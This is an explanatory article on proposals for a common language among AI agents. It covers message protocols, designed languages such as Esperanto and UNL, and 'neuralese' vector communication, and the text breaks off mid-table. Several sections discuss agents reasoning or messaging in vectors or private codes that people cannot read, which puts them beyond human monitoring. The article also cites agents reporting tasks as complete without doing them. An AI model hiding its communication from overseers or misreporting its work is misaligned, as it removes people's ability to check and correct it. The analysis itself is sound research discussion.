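# A common language for AI agents: the proposals, the evidence and human oversight

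## How AI agents talk to each other now, and what could replace it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking actions and exchanging messages. One agent might search for hotel rooms, compare prices, write to the hotel's own agent and pay. Most agents today run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. When two of them work together, they mostly write to each other in a human language, usually English. They use English because their models learned to write from vast amounts of human text, much of it in English, not because anyone chose it as suited to the job.

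Researchers disagree about whether agents should keep communicating this way. Some propose a common language designed for agents and built from human languages. Others would let the models develop their own codes, or exchange the numbers inside their networks instead of words. Still others want to restrict agents to language that people can read. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how much more efficient a machine code would be and whether people could still follow it, and partly about how much added efficiency would justify losing the ability to read agents' messages.

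### Tokens and vectors

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed list. For each token it reads, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the numbers based on the tokens that came before. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token on the list. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model therefore communicates in tokens even though it computes with vectors.

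Converting the vector to a token discards much of its information. *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, estimates that passing on the whole vector could transmit over 1,000 times more information than passing on the token. Choosing one token from a list of about 100,000 conveys log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits, which is roughly the space a computer uses to store one number of a vector, and the vector contains thousands of numbers. The estimate is of capacity, and only experiments can show how much of that capacity holds anything useful to the receiver.

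Agents use text, despite it being such a narrow channel, partly because models are trained to produce it. Text also works between different models. Two models from different makers may use vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same position may not mean the same thing in both. One model therefore can't interpret the other's vectors until someone trains a converter. English text needs no converter, and it also suits the people who write the agents' instructions and read their logs.

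### The envelope and the letter

Any message between programs has a format and content. The format specifies the sender, the recipient, the type of message and how it travels. The content is what the sender wants to communicate, and it has to be in some language. Debates about a "common language for agents" often fail to distinguish the two, even though engineers have been standardising formats for thirty years and have left the language of the content almost entirely open.

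The first widely known attempt, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), dates from the early 1990s and served programs that could not understand English. Every KQML message opens with a performative, a word that specifies what kind of act the message is, followed by labelled fields. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in their lecture notes, translate the performative "ask-if" as "is it true that…" and "tell" as "it is true that…". In an example from Finin's *The KQML Language*, a program asks a stock server for the price of an IBM share. The performative is "ask-one", because the sender wants a single answer. With "ask-all" the server would return every answer it has, and with "monitor" it would report each later change in the price. Separate fields hold the question, the name of the formal language it is written in, and the name of the ontology, an agreed set of terms for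 the subject. The software that carries KQML messages ignores the question, except to find where it begins and ends.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards association registered in Geneva, followed with its own Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL. Its message standard (FIPA, 2002) lists thirteen fields, of which only the performative is compulsory. The content and the name of the language it is written in are again in separate fields. FIPA left the receiver to interpret the content and warned that the sender and receiver might interpret expressions referring to particular things differently. Labrou, Finin and Peng called KQML and FIPA-ACL the only two fully specified agent languages at the time, and complained that arguments over their semantics had drawn attention away from the practical problems of making agents work.

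The content inside these wrappers was written in formal notations. KQML usually carried KIF, a language based on first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not". People had set KIF's grammar in advance, which makes it an early relative of the designed languages that some researchers now want for agents. But agents must agree on the terms for a domain before they can communicate about it, as Wooldridge and colleagues taught their students, and somebody had to write those terms down for every new domain.

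Language models loosened that requirement, and the current protocols reflect this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Its messages follow JSON-RPC, a standard text format that one program uses to call a function in another. MCP has been revised several times, and the latest version is dated 28 July 2026. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, reduces the protocol to four objects: a card that describes an agent and how to reach it, a task with an identifier and a state, messages, and the products of the task. The protocol specifies all of this in detail, including nine possible task states and a named error for trying to cancel a finished task. Yet a message may contain text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data, and in Ghumare's sample program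 the text is "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls". A2A also treats the other agent as opaque, so its memory, model and plans stay hidden.

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) comes closest to specifying a language. Ecma International, the body behind the JavaScript standard, approved it in December 2025, and Ecma International (2025) described it as a "universal envelope protocol" in the announcement. Each message has a format field, a subformat field and the content, so an ordinary message is labelled as English text. Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025) requires every conforming program to handle English text. Programs may also handle other formats, including private ones that two parties define between themselves.

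Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents*, argue that fixed data structures are brittle, since a small change on one side can break the exchange. If the parties send natural language instead, each can use its own model to translate between the message and its internal representation. Xing and colleagues expect most content to be natural-language text. They concede that these translations can alter meaning, and suggest guarding against this with labels, structured attachments and references to ontologies, which would bring back an agreed list of terms.

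The protocol that carries agents' messages can be made more efficient separately from the language the messages are written in. Xing and colleagues report that in one three-agent customer-support workflow, the delay from coordinating the agents was 8.4 to 9.6 times as long with a standard A2A implementation as with NLIP on two computers, and about 4 times as long on a faster one. Most of the gap came from opening connections, and it shrank when the software kept them open, to 1.27 times on one machine. These timings exclude the language models' own work, so they don't show whether English is an inefficient language for the messages.

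### One request in four forms

The message envelopes that agents use today could carry any of four kinds of content. A natural language, such as English or Swahili, is one that developed among people. A designed language has a vocabulary and grammar that people or a model deliberately created. An emergent convention is a word, code or rule that agents settle on through repeated use, without anyone specifying it. In vector communication, agents exchange the numbers inside their neural networks instead of text.

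Suppose one agent asks another to book the cheaper of two rooms, A and B, unless it has no lift. The last three messages in the table are invented for the comparison.

| Option | The message | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Book the cheaper of two rooms unless it has no lift. | Anyone who reads English |
| Designed language | `c = cheaper(A, B); if lift(c): book(c); else: stop` | Anyone who has learned the notation, and most programmers without learning it |
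| Emergent convention | Usual pick, A/B. | Only those who know what "usual pick" has come to mean between these agents |
| Vectors | 0.13, −1.07, 0.52, 2.20 and several thousand more numbers | No person directly; a model that can take such vectors as input |

The English version is easy to read, but it leaves open whether the agent should book the other room or nothing if the cheaper one has no lift. People and language models both fill such gaps from common sense, though two models may fill them differently. The designed version closes the gap because its author had to write something after "else". That precision takes effort, and it helps only if "stop" was what the customer wanted.

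A designed language that borrows its roots from human languages, as Esperanto does, reads like an ordinary sentence rather than program code: *Rezervu la pli malmultekostan el du ĉambroj, krom se ĝi ne havas lifton.* English or French speakers who have never studied Esperanto can probably pick out the words for "reserve", "rooms" and "lift", though perhaps not "unless". The readability of a designed language depends a great deal on who designed it and for whom.

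The emergent convention is harder to check in a different way, because a reader can misunderstand it without noticing, whereas he would know that he didn't understand a page of numbers. A person checking the log would understand each word of "usual pick" and miss the condition about the lift. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a real case from simulated towns that Baronchelli and his colleagues studied. Agents there used "clean null" to mean that a sound test of some claim had found nothing, and one agent then made the phrase a result code in a grading tool. To know what the code meant, a reader would have had to know what the tool counted as a proper test.

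Exchanging vectors, as in the vector row, requires that the receiving model can take in numbers where it would normally take in tokens, and that those numbers represent the same thing in both models. This is easiest when both agents are copies of one model whose operator can access its internals, and hardest between companies, where A2A assumes that agents can't see each other's internals. A2A's raw bytes or an NLIP private format could carry the vector, but neither would enable the receiving model to interpret it.

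Real systems can mix these forms. Agents that start in English may develop their own conventions within it, a designed language may change once agents use it, and an agent may reason in vectors and then write its message in English.

### What people mean by "neuralese"

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed the word "neuralese" for messages between agents. Its agents were small neural networks, not language models, and learned to cooperate in games by sending each other vectors. In one game, two cars have to cross the same intersection without being able to see each other. They avoid a collision, but an onlooker cannot tell from the vectors whether the cars are giving their exact coordinates at every step or just announcing when they enter and leave, a difference that would be obvious in English. The paper's main contribution was a method for translating such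 messages. Slides by Andreas and colleagues show one message of six numbers, beginning 1.0 and 2.3, translated as "all clear".

*AI 2027* applied the word "neuralese" to what happens within a single model. Language models reason by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and reading them back. *AI 2027* compares this to a person with short-term memory loss who must put every thought on paper. In the scenario, a fictional company feeds vectors from the model's late layers back into its early ones, so the model can reason without writing out each step. The company also replaces the model's written notes with stored vectors. All of a company's agents share some of these stores, which makes thinking hard to distinguish from talking. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that the AIs in the story also send such vectors to each other.

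When the AI Futures Project published the scenario, it knew of no leading company that used fed-back vectors in its best models, and it guessed that training was the obstacle. A model can train on all the words of a known sentence at once, because it has every earlier word in advance, but with fed-back vectors it must work through the sentence one step at a time. In the scenario, vectors become the better option by April 2027. The project also allows for models that think in artificial languages people find hard to interpret, a different development that would have much the same effect on the story.

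Others have since used "neuralese" to cover encoded reasoning as well, meaning text that has drifted from ordinary usage or conceals a message. Baronchelli, who traces the word's history, cites a 2025 research agenda that still kept the two apart. By his account, Microsoft's safety report of December 2026, which argues for keeping agents open to monitoring, uses the word for any AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or unintelligible to them.

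Newspapers then described it as a secret language. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That AI Agents Are Using a Language Humans Can't Understand* (2026) presents agents as already using it, but in the article's summary Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warns that they "could" exchange numerical information this way. Scribner's *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (2026) explains the vectors correctly. It also notes that researchers have seen neuralese in controlled experiments, but that Smith did not specify which agents had begun to communicate this way, or how many.

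From here on, "neuralese" means reasoning or messages in vectors, except where a source plainly uses the word more broadly. "Vector communication" means only the messages. A code of words or symbols that people cannot follow is not neuralese in this narrow sense, because agents still exchange it as text. An outsider can copy that text, count its symbols and try to decipher it.

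## The case for a designed common language built from human languages

English has irregular plurals, words with several meanings and sentences that a reader can parse in more than one way. People learn to handle these as children, and language models learn to by training on enormous amounts of text. Some researchers think programs that write mostly to other programs shouldn't have to deal with them. They would design a language for AI that draws on human languages but leaves out the irregular and ambiguous parts.

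### What Wang and Wen propose

In *Building A Unified AI-centric Language System*, Wang and Wen (2025) object to several features of human languages. Many languages make the word for a nurse or an engineer masculine or feminine, and a model trained on such text may learn to link the job with one sex. Models also have to learn irregular forms, such as "mice" for "mouse", one at a time, and the meaning of some words and sentences depends on context. Wang and Wen attribute these features to people's need to speak aloud, share a culture and settle meanings gradually over centuries. Machines need none of this, and could in principle exchange a single symbol that nobody can pronounce.

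They give six criteria for a better language:

1. Clarity: every sentence has exactly one parse, meaning one grammatical structure.
2. Regularity: there are no irregular forms.
3. Conciseness: messages take fewer tokens.
4. An adaptable vocabulary: the language can add words freely, so no word needs several meanings.
5. Little dependence on context: the reader rarely has to work out what a word like "it" refers to.
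6. Computational efficiency: a program can parse any sentence quickly and always gets the same result.

To use the language, developers would first translate a model's training text into it, then train the model on the translation. If a user asked a question in Swahili, for example, a translator would convert the question into the new language and the model's answer back into Swahili. Two agents talking to each other could skip the translation, which is why Wang and Wen describe the language as a possible "universal interchange format".

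A simpler version would leave the training data alone and use the designed language only for messages. Its designers could still publish a grammar for anyone to learn, which isn't possible with a model's internal vectors. Software could also reject a malformed message before an agent acted on it, much as a compiler rejects a faulty program.

Wang and Wen's argument about efficiency is weaker. It relies partly on the finding that researchers can remove a large share of a trained language model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens should influence the current one, without much loss of performance. Wang and Wen suggest that a more structured language would allow developers to shrink models further. But spare heads show that a network is larger than its task requires, and engineers also prune networks that process images rather than language. To link the spare heads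 to English, researchers would have to train one copy of a network on English and another on a designed language, then show that the second copy could lose more heads.

### The experiment nobody has run

Wang and Wen propose a test of roughly this kind. Researchers would build a toy language with a small grammar and a systematic vocabulary, then train two models of the same size and design, one on the toy language and the other on English. They would compare the models on answering questions, classifying texts and summarising, and measure tokens, running time, memory, accuracy and fairness. Wang and Wen report no results, and nobody appears to have run the comparison since. It would be difficult because both models would need training text with the same content. If the toy language could express only simple things, its model's tasks would be easier for reasons unrelated to grammar.

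The nearest published result has this weakness. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026), a study of word order, trained small models on sentences that a program had generated from artificial grammars. These models had as many layers and attention heads as the study's natural-language models, though a smaller token vocabulary, and they predicted the artificial languages better than the other models predicted the natural ones. But sentences generated at random from a grammar aren't about anything, so a model can predict them well once it has learned the rules and how common each word is. Predicting the next word of an encyclopaedia also takes some knowledge of the world.

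A second study, *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025), compared models trained on ordinary English or Japanese with models trained on the same text in altered word orders. The original was significantly easier to learn in only one of ten comparisons, which concerned the order of verb and object in English. Nobody had designed the altered versions to be better, so the results don't rule out gains from a good design. Still, if such large changes in word order barely affect learning, tidying up the grammar may not help models much either.

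### Esperanto, Lojban and the value of borrowed words

Wang and Wen take Esperanto as a model of simplicity and Lojban as a model of logical clarity. L. L. Zamenhof published Esperanto in 1887 as a neutral language for everyone. Every noun ends in -o and every adjective in -a, and speakers build long words from a stock of unchanging roots and affixes. About 80% of the vocabulary comes from Romance languages. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) cites estimates of 1,000 to 2,000 native speakers and tens of thousands to several million second-language speakers. This is far fewer than Zamenhof hoped for, but no other constructed language has nearly as many.

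Esperanto also has over 380,000 Wikipedia articles, so language models have been trained on a good deal of it. In de Gibert and de Gibert's tests, Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, scored 62.9 for translating Esperanto into English, on a scale that measures overlap with a human translation. The best dedicated translation system scored 67.3. Both scored lower when translating English into Esperanto. Wang and Wen's argument requires that models learn Esperanto more easily than other languages, and these scores don't show whether they do.

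Lojban's designers went further than Zamenhof and gave it a grammar in which each sentence has only one parse. Lojban has remained a language for enthusiasts. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected translated sentences in 21 constructed languages and found about 45,000 for Lojban, compared with nearly 21 million for Esperanto.

Jeong and colleagues' results give the best evidence for building an AI language out of human ones rather than from scratch. They asked twelve models to translate between English and each language, and scored the results on the same overlap scale. Models with published weights averaged 35.2 when translating into English from languages that borrow their vocabulary, such as Interlingua, and 14.5 from languages with invented vocabularies, such as Klingon. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2 respectively. Borrowing helps less if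 the designer then alters the words a lot. Models did poorly on Volapük, an older rival of Esperanto that takes its roots from European languages but makes them hard to recognise. Jeong and colleagues note that human learners had the same trouble with it.

The advantage of familiar words shrinks with training. Jeong and colleagues trained one mid-sized model on about a million tokens in each of eight languages, a tiny amount by industry standards. Its score for translating into Lojban rose from 9.0 to 43.5, and into Klingon from 7.9 to 56.5. Teaching existing models a designed language for their messages therefore seems to take little training, and may not require translating a model's entire training data. However, these scores measure only translation, and translating a sentence into Lojban is easier than negotiating a contract in it.

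### Pivot languages and what became of them

Engineers have tried using designed languages between computers before, mainly for translation. In 1979 Toon Witkam, who worked for the Dutch software company BSO, thought of using Esperanto as a pivot, an intermediate language that a computer translates every other language into and out of. Twelve languages need 132 one-way translators without a pivot and 24 with one. The idea became the Distributed Language Translation (DLT) project, which Witkam (2006) describes in *History and Heritage of the DLT (Distributed Language Translation) project*. The European Community paid for a feasibility study in 1982, and from 1984 the Dutch government and BSO shared the cost of a six-year pilot with ten full-time staff.

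Witkam also hoped that Esperanto would reduce the amount of data transmitted. A student working with him found that a compression scheme could store Esperanto in an average of 19 bits per word, compared with 40 to 48 bits for ordinary computer text. That text was uncompressed, though, and English can be compressed too.

In the feasibility study, Witkam modified Esperanto to remove its remaining grammatical ambiguities. By the end of the pilot, after years of work on the problem, his team had dropped practically all of these changes. They had concluded that context and large collections of translated text resolved ambiguity better, and ordinary Esperanto also let them use existing texts. BSO then failed to find an investor for a commercial version, which it expected to cost between 18 million and over 200 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro), and the project ended in 1990. Lack of money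 stopped DLT, but the team had already given up on an unambiguous Esperanto for technical reasons.

Their modified Esperanto also remained partly ambiguous. Pool (2007), in *Web-Scale Expressivity and Ambiguity in a Translation Interlingua*, examined 32 controlled languages, which are human languages with restricted grammar or vocabulary, looking for one that could express ordinary web pages about health and human rights. Attempto Controlled English, a restricted English that a program can convert into logic, and two other candidates were too restricted or too poorly documented to express most of his test sentences. DLT's modified Esperanto could express them all, and it prevented most grammatical ambiguity but not most ambiguity of meaning.

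One of Pool's sentences was "Avoid prolonged exposure to excessive heat and humidity." The DLT language uses endings and marks to show whether "excessive" applies to the humidity as well as the heat. It has no way to show whether heat and humidity are each harmful alone or only together, which matters more to anyone following the advice.

The United Nations University made a more ambitious attempt in 1996 with the Universal Networking Language (UNL), a notation meant only for computers. It represents a sentence as a network of concepts joined by labelled links, such as "agent" or "place". About 200 specialists around the world worked on it in the first phase. According to UNL Archive's *The UNL Programme (1996-2015)*, they had compiled dictionaries for fifteen languages by the turn of the millennium, but by the mid-2000s the programme could no longer fund its language centres at the same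 level. New money revived it, but it stopped operating at the end of 2015, by which time funding had moved to translation methods that learn from data. The foundation behind it dissolved in 2024.

Restricted languages have done better in narrow fields. Caterpillar, the maker of construction machinery, had a controlled English for its product manuals. PanLex's *Interlingual Technology Preview* describes software that helped authors write in it so that a computer could translate the manuals into French and Spanish. A manual covers a limited range of subjects and the company can tell its authors how to write, but a common language for agents would have neither advantage.

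Much of the expense of DLT and UNL was the labour of experts who wrote dictionaries, grammars and translations, and a language model could now do a good deal of that work. But language models can also translate directly between most large languages, which removes the main reason for building a pivot language. Anyone proposing a designed language now has to show that machines communicate better in it than in English, which neither project tried to show.

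### Languages that models design

A model could also design the language. AI agents have made their own suggestions, including a symbol system that one proposed on Moltbook, a social network for agents. *ConlangCrafter* (Alper, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025), the most careful study of this ability, used language models to construct complete languages in stages. The model designs the sounds, then the grammar, then the vocabulary, and finally translates sentences, adding words and rules as needed. In the first two stages, it lists ten features with five options each, and a random number generator picks among the options. The model then checks its work for contradictions and corrects them.

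One of the languages has no consonants, and another, for an imaginary species of octopus-like aliens, uses colours and tentacle gestures instead of sounds. On a set of basic grammatical features, the languages differed from each other more than natural languages do.

The models were less reliable at following the rules of the languages they had designed. For each language, Alper and colleagues had the model translate ten test sentences and a second model check whether each translation obeyed the language's rules. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three models tested, 54% of translations were fully consistent, up from 32% when the model designed the whole language from a single prompt. Two linguistics students spent about 35 hours checking the results, and their judgements broadly tracked the second model's scores but were somewhat more lenient. A language whose designer breaks its rules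 in nearly half of the sentences would be too unreliable for instructions to pay or delete something.

These figures probably understate what models can do now, because they come from 2025 models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones. Alper and colleagues also wanted varied languages for fiction and games, and the random choices that produced this variety made the languages harder to use consistently. A designer who wanted a simple language for agents would choose the easiest option each time and have a conventional program check every sentence against the grammar.

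### One ambiguous sentence, counted in tokens

"I saw the man with the telescope" is a standard example of ambiguity because either the speaker looked through the telescope or the man had it. UNL Archive uses almost the same sentence to explain why UNL has to record who had the telescope and whether "saw" is the past tense of "see" or a tool for cutting wood.

The table gives each reading in ordinary English, in a notation like program code and in an invented language. The invented language has no articles. It borrows *per* from Esperanto to show that someone uses a tool, and *kun* to show that the person just mentioned has something. Each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, though real models divide text slightly differently.

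| Form | Who had the telescope | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| I saw the man with the telescope | Unclear | 7 |
| Through the telescope I saw the man | The speaker | 7 |
| I saw the man who had the telescope | The man | 8 |
| `saw(I, man, using: telescope)` | The speaker | 10 |
| `saw(I, man(has: telescope))` | The man | 11 |
| I saw man per telescope | The speaker | 5 |
| I saw man kun telescope | The man | 5 |

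English can remove this ambiguity with at most one extra token, so an agent doesn't need a new language to be clear. The code-like notation is the longest, because its brackets and labels are tokens too. The invented language is the shortest, but only because it leaves out "the" twice. Those two words show that the speaker means a particular man and a particular telescope, and a language that kept this information would have to mark it somehow.

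The counts for the invented language also assume that its words are in the model's token list. Existing lists come largely from English text, and a model splits an unfamiliar word into several tokens. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, replaced pairs of English words with invented ones and found that the number of tokens rose even though the vocabulary shrank. A designed language would need its own token list, and models trained with it, to be short in practice.

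A translator also cannot produce an unambiguous sentence from an ambiguous one unless it knows what the writer meant. An agent composing its own message knows what it means and can pick *per* or *kun*. A program that translates a user's English, or a library of existing books, often has to guess. DLT planned to ask the author whenever a sentence was unclear, but reviewers warned that the questions could become too much. If the translator guesses instead, its guess will look as definite as the rest of the text, and a later reader won't be able to tell that the original was ambiguous. This is a serious problem for Wang and Wen's first step, translating the training data, because nobody can ask millions of authors what they meant.

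### Whether ambiguity is a fault

All this assumes that ambiguity is a defect. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that it makes a language more efficient as long as context helps the listener to work out the meaning. Their argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the possible meanings of a message have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of the meaning is

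H(meaning) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally likely meanings have an entropy of 1 bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. On average, context can't increase this uncertainty, so H(meaning | context) ≤ H(meaning), and the two are equal only when the context gives no information about the meaning. A message only has to supply the information missing from the context. Anything more repeats what the listener already knows, but a message that supplies only the missing information will look ambiguous to anyone who reads it without the context.

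Suppose agents use the word "book" both for reserving something and for a printed volume. Half of their conversations are about travel and half about publishing. In travel conversations, "book" means "reserve" 95% of the time, and in publishing conversations 5% of the time. Over all conversations the two meanings are equally common, so the entropy is 1 bit. For a listener who knows the topic it is

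−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

The other 0.71 bits come from context. If the agents added a token to "book" every time to show which meaning they intended, they would need 100 extra tokens for 100 uses. They would need only about five if they marked just the meaning that is unusual for the topic, and a listener who knew the topic and the rule would always know which one they meant.

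English pronouns work in a similar way. *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of "her" and "herself". People usually act on others, so English uses the short form for that and adds "-self" for the rarer case in which someone acts on herself. A language with "her-other" for the common case and "her" for the rare one could express the same things, but less efficiently.

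Piantadosi and colleagues also argue that a language gains from using its easiest words for more than one meaning. They tested this on roughly 650,000 word forms in English, German and Dutch, and found that short and frequent forms do have more meanings. They were trying to refute Chomsky's view that language did not develop for communication. The linguist Peter Svenonius replied, in *Language is only used for communication*, that they had misunderstood Chomsky. His criticism concerns the biological nature of language and does not affect the arithmetic of entropy.

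This may not all apply to AI agents, because a model does about the same amount of computation for every token, common or rare, whereas a person saves effort by saying a short word. A designed language could give each of the two meanings of "book" its own one-token word, and the only drawback would be the extra space used in the token list. Wang and Wen's adaptable vocabulary is therefore compatible with short messages, at least for single words.

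Their wish to reduce dependence on context is harder to reconcile with conciseness. UNL avoids pronouns that refer back to earlier words, so "The monkey took the banana and ate it" becomes, in effect, "The monkey took the banana and the monkey ate the banana". This takes eleven words instead of eight, though the shorter sentence was already clear. Working out what "it" refers to takes a model almost no extra computation, unless the model reasons about the question in writing, whereas each additional token requires another pass through the network.

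Regneri and colleagues tested directly whether ambiguity makes a language harder for a model to learn. They took a collection of recipes and a collection of children's stories and merged pairs of words into single invented words. Some pairs had unrelated meanings, such as "marmalade" and "structure", which became "structalade". Others had similar meanings, such as "mango" and "papaya", which became "papango". They then trained small models of equal size from scratch on each version of the text. Once the text contained 20 or more invented words, the models predicted it significantly better overall than the original. This was partly because there was less to predict, since a model producing "papango" doesn't have to choose between two fruits. However, the models did worse in passages that contained words like "structalade" than elsewhere. Wang and Wen are right that words with unrelated meanings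 cause some difficulty, but in this experiment the difficulty was confined to the passages containing them, and the benefit of a smaller vocabulary outweighed it.

Piantadosi and colleagues' argument assumes that speaker and listener use context in nearly the same way. Two copies of one model halfway through a long task probably do, but two agents from different companies that have never exchanged a message may not, and for them it can be worth using extra tokens to be clear. Pilots do this when they spell out letters as "Alpha" and "Bravo", which take longer to say than "A" and "B" but are harder to confuse over a bad radio link. A designed language makes most sense where the parties share little context and a mistake has serious consequences, such as in a payment between strangers' agents.

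### Keeping a designed language fixed

A language that people use will change, whatever its designers intend. Pool points out that Esperanto has developed without regulation for a century. Klaus Schubert, the chief grammarian of DLT, thought this was part of what made it useful. In *Ausdruckskraft und Regelmäßigkeit* he described how use had turned Esperanto from an artefact into a language. A language that stays fixed becomes outdated. More than 15 years after UNL was first designed, UNLwiki's *UNL Panel* acknowledged that the language had aged and its specification needed updating.

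Agents would face the same choice, because they will keep meeting things that the original vocabulary has no word for. Somebody could maintain an official dictionary, as UNL's language centres did, but agents would then have to wait for new entries or describe new things in old words. Toki Pona, a constructed language with only about 130 words, relies on such descriptions. Jeong and colleagues give the examples of a hovercraft, which becomes a "water-moving house", and an eel, which becomes a "rope fish". The largest models they tested scored 52.1 for writing Toki Pona but only 34.5 for translating it into English, the reverse of the usual pattern, because the reader has to guess which of many possible things such a phrase describes.

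If agents could add words themselves, the language would keep up with their work but might soon differ from one group of agents to another. Experiments have tested whether agents drift this way without being told to. A parser that enforced the grammar would offer limited protection, because it checks only whether a sentence is well formed. Agents can also give an old word a new meaning, as happened with "clean null" in Baronchelli's simulated towns, and the parser would still accept it.

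## The case for letting models exchange their own codes or internal vectors

A designed language could remove irregular verbs and double meanings, but agents would still have to put their messages into words. Language models compute with long lists of numbers, so some researchers think any language made for people, however well designed, is the wrong medium for models to use with each other.

Drexler (2021) made an early version of the argument in *Language for Intelligent Machines*. He argued that vectors are strictly more expressive than words, because a vector can stand for any word and also for things that words describe badly, such as an image. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* paraphrases him as saying it would be strange if the best language for intelligent machines consisted of tokens for "mouth noises". Drexler proposed that machines link vectors in graphs, which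 would serve as a grammar, rather than send bare strings of them. The result would look something like UNL's networks of concepts, with learned vectors in place of dictionary entries.

### How writing a message loses information

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) make the case most fully in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* They describe an agent's internal state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To send a message, the agent converts that state into a sentence. Many different states lead to the same sentence, so the receiver cannot recover the exact state from the words.

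Suppose one agent writes to another, "Room A is cheaper." It may have checked both prices a minute ago. Or it may have only last week's price list, and its model may give the claim a probability of 60%. The sentence is the same in both cases. The receiving agent builds its own state, ĥ, from the sentence, and ĥ will almost never equal h. When it writes to a third agent, it loses some information again. Zhou and colleagues add up the squared differences over all rounds of a conversation, averaged over the agents:

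L = Σₜ E‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

They argue that this total cannot fall to zero as long as agents rely on ordinary language. The same reasoning applies to Esperanto or to Wang and Wen's proposed language, because different states can still produce the same sentence when the grammar is clearer.

The argument is theoretical, and Zhou and colleagues ran no experiments. Its weak point is that L counts every difference between the two states, whether or not it matters. An agent booking the cheaper room needs to know which one that is, and perhaps how old the prices are, but it has no use for most of the other agent's state. The sender could also have written "Room A was cheaper last week", so English did not force it to leave out the date. Subtracting one state from another makes sense only if the same position means the same thing in both, which is true of two copies of one model but not of models in general.

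Errors may not build up faster in text than in vectors. Ten agents can pass on a sentence unchanged, whereas a vector converted ten times may pick up a small error each time. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* raises the possibility that separate units such as words are more reliable than continuous thoughts because errors in them are easier to correct.

Zhou and colleagues also cite agents that reported tasks as complete without carrying them out, and agents that pursued inconsistent subgoals when given vague goals such as "optimize efficiency". Vectors would not obviously help with either failure. The vague goal usually comes from a person, and an agent whose internal state wrongly marks a task as complete would send the same mistake in vectors. Zhou and colleagues partly accept this, since they also blame training. Models are trained to predict the next token in a single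 stream of text, not to keep track of which agent has which role. They want developers to build new models that exchange internal states from the start, not just connect existing models in a new way.

### How much a vector can hold

A token from a list of 100,000 carries its maximum of 16.6 bits only if every token is equally likely. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for

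4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

which is as much as about 3,950 tokens. An agent would have to write several pages of text to match the raw room in one vector.

But agents write pages of text when they need to. Liu (2026) points out in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of these methods, that the limit of about 17 bits applies to each token, not to the whole message. Liu's more practical worry is that an agent with a limited message length will leave out its doubts and the alternatives it considered.

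Even if a vector has room for a lot of information, it is useful only if the sender puts something relevant into it and the receiver can get it out. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much a model can get out. For each text, they placed one extra vector in front of it and, without changing the model, adjusted the vector's numbers until the model could reproduce the text from it. With Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, with at least 99% of the tokens correct.

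By Kuratov and colleagues' measure, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits, or 7% of its raw capacity. That was enough for 1,568 tokens because the model could predict much of the text without the vector. When they used random words, which a model can't predict, the limit fell to 792 tokens, but the vector still supplied about 4,500 bits.

Even 7% is a best case, because reaching it took a separate search for each text and a lot of computing. Methods that compress a text just by running it through a model fit about ten tokens into each vector without loss. The vectors an agent produces mid-task have not been prepared to hold compressed text, since training has shaped them mainly to predict the next token.

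Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) derive a lower ratio in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. Assuming that models represent concepts as directions in vector space, they prove that the amount of text needed to express a series of vectors without loss grows with the length of the vectors. For Qwen3 8B, which has 4,096 numbers per vector, they calculate that one vector can carry as much information as up to 377 tokens. This is a tenth of the raw ratio, or roughly 1.6 bits for each number instead of 16. The figure still describes capacity, because a receiver seldom needs a lossless copy of the sender's vectors.

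### Text codes and vector messages

People who want machines to have their own language may mean that models would write compact codes for each other in ordinary tokens, or that they would skip tokens and pass vectors directly.

A text code shortens messages by packing more information into each token. Kuratov and colleagues' longest texts, taken from novels and fan fiction, contained 4,900 bits in 1,568 tokens, or only about 3 bits per token out of a possible 17. A perfect code could therefore cut such texts to roughly a fifth of their length. Real codes are unlikely to get close, because a message in which no token helps predict the next looks like noise, and models have had little training on such text.

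The main advantage of a text code is that any model that reads text can receive it, including one available only through a chat interface. To understand it, the receiver needs a key, some examples or a little training, and the message can be sent in the same formats as English. However, a text code doesn't answer Zhou and colleagues' objection, because different internal states will still produce the same message, as they do in English.

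Vector messages avoid this step, but the sender's operator has to reach inside the model to extract the numbers, and the receiver's operator has to reach inside another to insert them. What they can send varies a good deal:

| What the sender passes on | What it contains | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
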